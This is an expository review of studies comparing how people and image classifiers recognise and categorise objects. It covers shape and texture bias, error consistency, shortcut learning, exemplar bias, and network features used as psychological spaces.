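*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes the method that most later studies follow. People see a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or oven. The noise limits how much the brain can reprocess the picture, which makes for a fairer comparison with networks that process each picture in a single pass. The networks had learned 1,000 finer categories from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. To get a network's answer, the researchers added up its probabilities for all the breeds of dog, all the types of car and so on, and took the category with the highest total.

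Researchers altered photographs in twelve ways and compared how well three networks and people classified them, with five or six people in most experiments. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast, and much better with blur, rotation and random noise. With strong noise, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle, while people spread their answers across the categories.

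Training a network on altered pictures helped it mostly with the alteration it had trained on. A network trained on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, classified pictures with that noise better than people did. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

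### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Networks might fail on altered pictures because they rely on different features from people. To test this, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. It produced 1,280 pictures in which the shape came from one category and the texture from another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two:

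shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, while the four convolutional networks scored between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50, a widely used one, scored 22%. Convolutional networks build up their description of a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. Its shape bias was 81%. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network on almost every distortion except blur, without having trained on any of them. So this type of network can learn to use shape if its training pictures make shape the more useful cue, much as toddlers did when they learned names for objects that shared a shape.

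### The gap in accuracy

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. The amount of training data, which ranged from about a million pictures to about a billion, made the largest difference.

But larger training sets also make the test easier. Many pictures collected from the web are blurred, noisy or badly compressed, so such pictures are no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on them. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six alterations that are unlikely to appear online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another redraws it with bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers.

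The study tested 58 vision models, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people. On three of the six alterations, including the stickers, the best model did far better than the best person. On the other three, the best model and the best person did about equally well, although people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the best of 58 models is likely to be further above average than the best of 19 people. Even so, people no longer have the large lead they had in 2018.

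When Li and colleagues trained one of the models on the new alterations, its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on pictures with stickers and from 45% to 81% on mosaics. The altered pictures therefore contained information that the model had not been using before this training.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to tell these cases apart. It starts with the proportion of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, c_obs. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, the expected proportion is

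c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 70 right. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so their observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Error consistency is therefore (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.21. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two fail on exactly the same pictures.

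In the 2020 study, people agreed with each other well beyond chance, and networks did so even more, despite their different designs. But agreement between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for the pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

Larger training sets have narrowed this gap only for some alterations. In the 2021 comparison, more accurate models also made more human-like errors on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. On the other 12, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like. In 2025, Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for their new alterations, about the same range as for older models. They conclude that the models have become more accurate by using strategies that people don't use.

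However, the measure can make accurate models look unlike people. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that it can't be high when accuracies differ greatly. For example, if a person gets 60% of the pictures right and a model gets 95% right, their error consistency is only 0.15, even if the person also fails on every picture that the model gets wrong. If the two are equally accurate, the score is easier to interpret, because it equals the probability that one copies the other's answer instead of answering independently.

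The scores are also imprecise. Klein and colleagues calculated that with 400 pictures, a 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed the 2021 data, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models could have been due to chance. Ranking models by how human-like their errors are therefore requires far more human data than most studies have collected.

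Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, tried to make the comparison fairer by grouping alterations according to how hard people find them. They measured difficulty as the drop in people's accuracy compared with unaltered pictures, in units of the normal variation between people. This puts a slight blur and a strong loss of contrast on the same scale. They left out the hardest group, in which people were only guessing, because errors made by guessing don't show how people recognise objects.

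Vision transformers are a newer type of network in which distant parts of a picture can influence each other directly. Their errors were less human-like than those of convolutional networks on moderately hard pictures, but more human-like on very hard ones. Vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text, matched human errors well on both. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agree with each other.

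The overall gap fits the earlier results, but the ranking of the two network types is less certain. Klein and colleagues' objection still applies, because grouping pictures by human difficulty doesn't make the models equally accurate. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on the easier pictures, which may have lowered the transformers' scores there.

### Did the shape test measure shape?

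The repainted pictures became the standard test of what networks rely on, but several groups challenged it in 2025 and 2026. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the program spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

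Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the pictures. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
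|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 did worst when Burgert and colleagues shuffled 36 small squares of the image, which keeps the texture but breaks up small shapes such as eyes and wheels. Smoothing should have hurt it most if it had relied mainly on texture. They conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape. Better training greatly reduced this dependence in the same type of network, and CLIP's results were almost the same as people's.

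The experiment is weaker evidence of whether networks recognise an object by its overall form. People did almost as well when the researchers shuffled nine large squares, presumably because one large piece, such as a bear's head, is often enough to identify the object. A network that relied only on such pieces could do just as well. Some modern training methods cut up or mask pictures, so shuffled squares may be more similar to the training images of networks trained that way.

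Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models recognise overall form in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 square patches in two ways, for example as a wolf and as an elephant, so only the arrangement distinguishes the two animals. A model scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, which guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

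The best of 86 models came close to people's score on the anagrams. A vision transformer trained on category labels got 24% of the pairs right, while one trained to match pictures with text got 78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs (76% and 75%). Training on repainted pictures raised a network's shape bias considerably but made little or no difference to its score on the anagrams. A network can therefore seem to prefer shape because it has become worse at using texture, without getting better at recognising whole shapes.

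Doshi and colleagues also examined how one of the better models, DINOv2, solved the task. The model's score collapsed when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its neighbours, but hardly changed when they allowed exchange only with more distant patches. The model was therefore combining information from across the picture, as the task requires.

The shape-bias formula can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that it gives the same score to a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a repainted picture contained. Their replacement test uses pictures designed to contain only a clear shape or only a clear texture, and measures how highly a model ranks the right answer among all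 its categories. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 showed no clear bias towards shape or texture, while DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, were biased towards shape.

But the new test measures how well a model can use each kind of information alone, while the original test measured which kind it relies on when they conflict. Kim and colleagues also chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, so a different choice could change how shape and texture compare.

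*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) looked for information about shape in the internal features of 25 models instead of in their answers. A simple classifier could use these features to tell which patches of an image belonged to an object and which to the background. For many models, it worked almost as well after the researchers replaced all the textures at random. Accuracy tended to fall more for models trained to name objects. The features contain information about shape, but a model doesn't necessarily use that information when it names the object.

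Some current image classifiers recognise whole shapes nearly as well as people do, though many others that are just as accurate on ordinary photographs do not. The general claim that classifiers rely on texture is therefore out of date. It was too strong even for the older convolutional networks, which depended heavily on small shapes.

### Shortcuts

Networks can also rely on features that have nothing to do with the object. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network's features could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, so it could do well without learning much about lungs. It did worse on X-rays from a third source.

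Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut predicts the right label in the training pictures but fails when conditions change. Testing the network on more X-rays from the same two hospital systems would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works there too. Similarly, a pigeon that sorted striped discs by tilt alone could do well in training and then fail in a new region.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested whether people and networks rely on the same shortcuts. In 2020, Gaurav Malhotra, Benjamin Evans and Bowers altered photographs by adding a feature that predicted the category, such as a noise pattern or a single coloured pixel. Standard networks learned to classify the photographs by this feature, even when it was only one pixel.

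In 2022, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers taught people and networks new categories of artificial objects. Shape predicted the category, but so did another feature, which was sometimes more reliable. People mostly relied on shape and overlooked many of the other features, even when these were better predictors. When shape didn't predict the category, they often failed to learn the categories. The networks preferred the other features, and relied on them more as they became more predictive. This was true even of networks that had already learned from repainted pictures to prefer shape.

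The results suggest that a preference for shape has different causes in people and in these networks. People bring a strong inductive bias to a new task, while the networks mostly rely on whatever predicts the label in that task. People's bias makes them less accurate when a patch of colour is the better clue, as in the experiment, but it probably helps them outside the laboratory, where such clues often change. The networks tested were older than the ones that do well on anagrams. Repeating the experiments with DINOv2 or a vision-language model would show whether networks that recognise shape better are also less likely to learn new shortcuts.

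### Experience, viewing time and other species

People have seen far more than a million images by adulthood, including many in fog, rain or poor light, so they might do well on altered pictures because they have had more practice with them. Children have seen fewer images, so testing them helps check this explanation. In 2023, Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann tested 146 children aged 4 to 15. Even the 4- to 6-year-olds did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet, and like adults they relied on shape. The researchers also estimated how many images the children had seen, and concluded that children need relatively little experience to handle distortion this well.

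The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision sharpens over the following years. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on pictures that improve in the same order as a child's vision. These networks relied much more on shape and classified distorted pictures better than networks trained on clear pictures from the start. This supports an explanation based on experience, but reliance on shape was measured with the repainted pictures, and scores on that test can rise without any improvement in recognising whole shapes.

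Viewing time could also explain some of the differences. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people might do better with more than 200 milliseconds, so their finding that models had overtaken people applied only to brief glimpses. But when Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds, the best models still matched or beat them. In 2025, Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues reported that children as young as three could recognise objects from sparse or disrupted outlines shown for only 100 milliseconds. The models they tested matched the children only after training on more examples than a child could have seen.

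Limited viewing time doesn't seem to explain the main accuracy results. It might still explain some of the difference in errors, because people who have time to look again may get different pictures wrong. Showing people the same pictures for 200 milliseconds and for several seconds would test this.

Other choices by the experimenter can also create or hide a gap between people and models. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small cut lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but computer models' accuracy by only 14, which seemed to show that people use features that the models lack. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) criticises this comparison because the crops had been chosen using people's responses. When the crops were chosen using a machine's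 responses instead, the machine's accuracy dropped sharply and people's did not.

Animals can also make different errors from people. In 2023, Anna Elisabeth Schnell and colleagues taught 11 rats and 45 people to tell objects apart. Both species could do the task with new images, but they had trouble with different pairs. The rats' performance was partly related to simple properties such as brightness. Macaques' errors are more like people's. In 2018, Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues found that networks could predict which kinds of object people and macaques confused, but not which individual pictures they found hard.

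### Does a matching score show a matching mechanism?

Many researchers use image classifiers as models of human vision, partly because networks predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. In 2022, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that such predictions are weak evidence that networks work like human vision. Features occur together in ordinary photographs. For example, things shaped like cats usually have fur, so a network that uses fur can predict the answers of a person who uses shape. To find out which feature matters, researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant, as psychologists do. Bowers and colleagues added that networks fail to reproduce most findings from such experiments.

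The journal published many replies alongside the article. James DiCarlo and colleagues objected that the critics offered no better model. They argued that shared benchmarks are the best way to compare models, and that researchers can add psychological experiments to them. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating many theories rather than a single theory, so the failure of one network is a reason to build another.

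Other researchers accepted much of the criticism. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) agrees that networks often reach human accuracy with different strategies, and says the problem is getting worse as networks grow, but that better data and learning methods can correct it. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes that networks are valuable tools and promising, but not yet adequate, models of how people recognise objects.

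More recent evidence supports Bowers and colleagues' warning about scores. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet images into a few broad groups. Networks that had learned only eight groups matched activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques at least as well as networks that had learned 1,000 categories. In the macaque primary visual cortex, an untrained network matched activity best. That network couldn't recognise any objects, so a high score alone doesn't show that a network sees as people do.

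Similarly, two observers can have high error consistency even if they use different features, because both may fail on pictures that are too dark or cluttered. A low score is stronger evidence that a classifier and people use different strategies, provided that they are about equally accurate and that people agree much better with each other than with the classifier. Otherwise, careless or random errors could also explain the low score.

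The anagrams suggest that the two sides' methods are compatible. The arrangement of the parts varies but the parts themselves do not, as Bowers and colleagues recommend, and every model is scored on the same test, as DiCarlo and colleagues prefer. A high score rules out the possibility that a model recognises objects only by their separate parts, though it doesn't prove that the model works like the human brain.

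## Can neural networks reproduce or predict how people categorise?

People and image classifiers learn what a dog looks like from very different examples, so the labels they give photographs of dogs can't show how each would extend the same new category. Some researchers therefore give networks the tasks that psychologists devised for people. Others use a network only to describe the pictures, then categorise them with a psychological model.

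### Withholding a combination of features

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) introduces a task that leaves one combination of features out of training, much like the task with no small light squares. For example, green objects might be called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner never sees a green circle in training and then has to name one. The table shows three training sets, and how an exemplar model would answer if the two labels were equally common and each mismatched feature multiplied similarity by 0.3.

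| Training set | Trained as "dax" | Trained as "fep" | Chance of calling a green circle "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | 50% |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | 77% |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple circles and purple diamonds | 61% |

With the cue-conflict set, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner picks up more easily. With the zero-shot set, a colour rule and overall resemblance both favour "dax". Partial exposure adds purple circles. These fit the rule "green means dax", so a learner with that rule has no reason to change its answer, but a learner that goes by resemblance will lean more towards "fep". Dasgupta and colleagues therefore define

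exemplar bias = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

This is 0 for a learner that follows the rule and 0.16 for the exemplar model in the table. The purple circles also bring the green circle within the trained range on both features, though it stays outside the convex hull of the training examples. A learner with an exemplar bias therefore does worse on an item after training that covers its values on more features.

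The researchers first tried simple models on points in two dimensions. A linear model had no exemplar bias, while Gaussian processes with a radial kernel had a large one, which grew as the kernel narrowed. Small neural networks fell in between.

Larger networks showed the bias on realistic material too. One network sorted film reviews into positive and negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It got 84% of the withheld combination right after zero-shot training, but only 30% after partial exposure. In image networks that classified photographs of celebrities, the bias varied with the pair of features. On average it remained even when neither feature was easier to learn, and network size did not affect it. Removing all the blond people who weren't men from one small network's training set raised its accuracy at recognising blond men as men from 60% to 75%.

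The networks might simply have learned the correlation that partial exposure creates between the two features. Dasgupta and colleagues checked this with another training set that had the same correlation, and accuracy hardly fell. But the check is weaker than it looks, because this set included some examples of the combination that the other sets withheld, which should have raised accuracy by itself.

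A low exemplar bias doesn't prove that a learner has stored a rule. An exemplar model can also have a low bias if it gives colour much more weight than shape. For example, if a colour mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.05 and a shape mismatch multiplies it by 0.8, the model calls the green circle "dax" about 95% of the time after either training set. The measure shows how many features a learner uses, and Dasgupta and colleagues describe the difference between rules and exemplars in the same way. They expected people to follow the colour rule after partial exposure, but compared the models only with one another.

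### Children and a network

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, tested both children and a convolutional neural network. They taught 24 children aged 5 to 7 to recognise six categories of invented objects, defined by shape, surface pattern or size. For each category, a child saw six pairs of objects, each for six seconds. The experimenter named the members in one, three or all six of the pairs, and otherwise said only "Look at these!" The child then picked out the members from 12 new objects. The researchers trained the network on the same kinds of pairs.

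In well-aligned pairs, the objects were easy to compare because they had few irrelevant differences. The table shows accuracy when only one pair had a label.

| Category defined by | Children, well-aligned pairs | Network, well-aligned pairs | Children, poorly aligned pairs | Network, poorly aligned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 79% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 81% | 72% |
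| Size | 69% | 91% | 56% | 100% |

Size was hardest for the children and shape for the network. More labels made no reliable difference to the children overall, but they helped the network, especially with patterns and well-aligned shapes.

The comparison was less equal than the design suggests. For unlabelled pairs, the network, unlike the children, received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category. It also went through its training material 200 times. The network's score covered every picture, but the children's score counted only how many of the six category members they found, so a child who said yes to every picture would have scored 100%. Each figure in the table comes from only eight children, so the opposite order of shape and size is more convincing than any single percentage. It also fits the shape bias that children have acquired by this age.

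### Networks that learn the six problems

Standard neural networks start without most of the expectations that people bring to an experiment. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, train some of these into a network before it sees human data. They use a Bayesian model, such as one that gives shorter logical rules higher probability, to generate many practice problems. They train the network on these until its answers are close to the Bayesian model's, then train it further on people's answers so that it can learn habits the Bayesian model leaves out. ERMI, by contrast, was trained on problems generated by a language model and never on human answers.

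One test used data from 96 younger and older adults on the first four of the six problem types devised by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Lake and colleagues scored each model by the log-likelihood of answers from people left out of the training, so scores closer to zero are better. The hybrid scored −5,261 and the Bayesian model −5,554. A network trained only on people's answers, without the practice problems, did worse than both, at −5,925. A hybrid trained on a different laboratory's study of the six types predicted these people almost as well as one trained on other people in the same study (−5,331 against −5,299).

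The hybrid also reproduced the shape of people's learning curves and the gap between the age groups, although its simulated learners were too accurate (87% for the younger group, compared with 79% for the real participants). But training covers every figure in these problems, so success on them does not test extrapolation.

Another of their tests, the number game, does involve new items. People see a few numbers that a hidden computer program has produced, such as 66 and 78, and judge which others it might produce. For that pair, the Bayesian model favoured multiples of 6, while people were more inclined to accept any even number. The hybrid learned people's preference. Its predictions for new sets of examples correlated 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the original Bayesian model. It still missed some of people's habits, such as accepting all the numbers in the eighties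 after seeing 8, 80 and 48.

Most of this improvement came from fitting people's answers rather than from using a network. When Lake and colleagues gave the Bayesian model about half a million parameters and fitted them to the same answers, its correlation rose to 0.78 and it gained about four-fifths of the hybrid's advantage in log-likelihood.

### Rules first, exceptions later

A much simpler network can reproduce how people learn Type V, which has a rule on one feature and an exception in each category. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to sort eight cartoon insects into Type V categories. They also trained 207 networks with 32 hidden units, each on the same sequence of insects that one of the people had seen. The table shows how many people and networks had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final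 test.

| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rule at first, then more and more exceptions | 65% | 51% |
| Rule and exceptions mixed throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Many exceptions at first, then fewer and fewer | 19% | 29% |

When rule-following items and exceptions were mixed throughout training, people and networks both scored below chance on the exceptions at first, because they applied the rule to them.

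The researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers (30%) to match people's average accuracy, so some of the agreement was built in. The benefit of starting with the rule didn't depend on this choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise they tried.

In the networks, early training on the rule had removed the irrelevant features from the hidden layer, and gradually adding exceptions helped to restore them. If this explains the benefit of starting with the rule, the benefit should be larger for learners who have already practised ignoring features. To test this, Rubruck and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 1,027 people first did a different task that needed either one feature or a combination of two, and were then taught the Type V problem. Starting with the rule increased the share who learned the exceptions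 from 42% to 79% after practice with one feature, and from 51% to 73% after practice with two. The networks showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with accuracy on the exceptions rising by 5 percentage points after practice with one feature and by 2 after practice with two. The researchers had refitted only the networks' rate of random answers.

When the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer, the earlier practice no longer affected the benefit, which supports their explanation in the case of the networks. The evidence for people is indirect and comes mainly from their response times.

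### Same and different

Image networks were well known to be poor at judging sameness. In 2018, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre reported that convolutional networks struggled to learn whether two shapes in a picture were the same. Qiu and Leong cite a 2023 study by Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues, in which convolutional networks trained from scratch relied on shortcuts and generalised worse than pretrained vision transformers.

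In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave more recent vision-language models a related task from research on children and apes. The model gets two pictures with the same made-up label, such as a row of circles and a row of triangles that both go small, large, small. It then chooses which of two other pictures has that label. One repeats the pattern with a new shape and, where possible, new sizes and colours. The other reuses objects from the examples but breaks the pattern. Either answer is acceptable, but young children and apes tend to choose the familiar objects, while adults tend to choose the pattern.

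| Model | Chose the pattern when answering directly | Chose the pattern after reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 83% |

The strongest models therefore extrapolate in the relational sense, because they apply a relation to objects with features they haven't seen under that label. GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5% on a harder relation, equality of number.

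Several smaller models chose the pattern more often when each picture contained more objects. One model's rate rose from 10% with two objects to 83% with twenty. Pigeons also had more trouble with sameness when displays contained few pictures. Random variation in the objects' exact colours and sizes made models choose the pattern less often. With the most variation tested, one large model's rate fell from about 100% to 92%, and a smaller one's from about 75% to 50%.

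Minegishi and colleagues also examined the internals of the models whose weights were public. Early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and later layers grouped them by their pattern. When a model answered directly, its answer depended on which grouping was stronger at the end. They identified parts of the network that pushed the answer towards the pattern. Disabling these parts also made the model worse at ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles. But when a model reasoned step by step, it reached the same human-like answer without depending on these parts.

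### Network features as a psychological space

Exemplar and prototype models need a representation of the stimuli to make predictions. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) used neural networks to represent photographs. The researchers collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people who sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs into the ten categories. They described each photograph in five ways, including its raw pixels and the final-layer features of two image classifiers, and fitted prototype and exemplar models to people's choices.

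The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Both kinds of model predicted people's categorisations well from the classifiers' features and poorly from pixels. They also predicted them better than the classifiers' own probabilities did, mainly for pictures that people disagreed about.

Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, unlike in most laboratory studies. Classifiers learn features that let a simple boundary separate the categories, which suits prototype models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of model also performed similarly when they used pixels instead of these features. Battleday and colleagues showed in simulations that exemplar models lose much of their advantage when there are many dimensions, even if the categories are complex.

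The most flexible prototype model had a separate weight for every dimension in every category, which would be 1,000 weights for 10 categories and 100 dimensions. The researchers guarded against overfitting by testing the models on photographs left out of the fitting, but those came from the same collection. People also agreed strongly about roughly 8,800 of the 10,000 photographs, so a model can do well overall by predicting the obvious answer. Nobody knows which birds or ships each person had seen before, and the exemplar model used 1,000 pictures per category as a substitute for each person's memories. The experiment therefore can't show whether any photograph was outside a person's experience.

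Rocks avoid part of this problem, because most people have never learned their geological types. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several models to rate how similar the rocks looked in all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs, on a scale from 1 to 9. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of ratings into an eight-dimensional map. They then put these maps into an exemplar model and fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment in which people learned to sort 120 rocks into ten types. The table shows how much of the variance in people's answers the exemplar model explained.

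| Source of the map | 3 fitted parameters | 16 fitted parameters and 5 extra dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| People's ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP features | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 features | 55.0% | 84.0% |

With three parameters, the map built from GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's choices better than the map built from people's own ratings. Its dimensions also resembled human ones. For example, positions on its lightness dimension correlated at 0.93 with those on the human map.

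Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs had received only one or two human ratings. GPT-4o may also have recognised some of the rock types and rated two pieces of granite as similar because both were granite, although the question was about appearance. A map that groups rocks by type would help predict people's correct answers, so checking the fit separately for their mistakes would show how much such recognition matters.

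GPT-4o's advantage almost disappeared in the larger model, which added attention weights and five dimensions already known to help with classification. These additions raised even ResNet-50 from 55% to 84%. A good fit from the larger model is therefore weak evidence about the network that supplied the map.

### Matching similarity judgements

Researchers also compare networks with human similarity judgements without using a model of categorisation. An early study, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017), found that networks explained these judgements better than lists of object features did. The networks did no better than category labels, and added little to what the labels could explain.

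In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argued that people organise their knowledge of objects at several levels, from fine distinctions to broad ones, and that vision models don't capture all of them. They trained one network to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust the features of other large vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements better at several levels and also performed better on out-of-distribution images. The second result is more informative, because a model adjusted towards human similarity judgements should match more of them.

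Mehta and Bonner got a closer match without training on human similarity judgements. They instead trained their networks to sort pictures into a few broad groups. To form the groups, they took the features of a pretrained network such as CLIP, found the directions in which pictures varied most, and divided the pictures in half along each one. Three divisions produce eight groups.

About 12,000 people picked the odd one out of three objects in a total of 4.7 million trials. The network trained on eight groups matched their choices better than every large pretrained model in the comparison. It also matched them better than a network trained on 1,000 categories, and did so for 82% of the objects. Networks trained on broad groups with only 1% of the pictures still matched people better than a 1,000-category network trained on all of them.

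CLIP's groups could have passed on some of what CLIP had learned from far more data. Mehta and Bonner therefore also defined eight groups by hand, according to whether things are natural or artificial, large or small, and found indoors or outdoors. These groups worked slightly less well than CLIP's, but still better than 1,000 categories. Groups based on raw pixels didn't work.

The score compares each object with all the others, most of which are very different from it. A network that separates animals, food and vehicles can therefore score well without making finer distinctions. People's similarity judgements may depend mostly on broad groups, but telling a wolf from a husky requires finer distinctions, so the network that best matches the judgements could be a poor model of how people categorise.

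### Does good prediction mean a shared way of generalising?

In the studies of photographs and rocks, the networks only gave each picture a position in a space. A psychologist's formula did the generalising by converting the distances between these positions into answers. The results are good evidence that networks can represent pictures in terms that matter to people, but they don't show that a network that learned the ten rock types would extend them as people do.

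Both studies also tested people on familiar kinds of pictures, for which different ways of generalising often lead to the same answer. Error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures, can reveal differences that accuracy hides, but it doesn't measure how either observer would categorise items in a region where they have seen no examples.

The task itself may cause some of the similarities between people and networks. People usually tell two items apart more easily near a category boundary than well inside a category, and trained networks show the same pattern. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive this pattern mathematically for any network that learns to identify categories efficiently, since small differences matter most near a boundary. Finding it in both people and networks is therefore weak evidence that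 they work alike in other ways.

Successfully predicting data before they are collected is stronger evidence for a model than fitting them afterwards. The second insect experiment comes closest to such a prediction, because the networks kept almost all their earlier settings and correctly predicted who would benefit more from starting with the rule. But its final test used the same eight insects as the training.

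The rock maps would allow a stricter test. Researchers could choose training rocks that leave one region of GPT-4o's map empty, fix the exemplar model's parameters using other rocks, and then ask people to classify rocks from that region. They could also test a network trained on the same rocks. As with the squares, they would need to analyse each person's answers separately.
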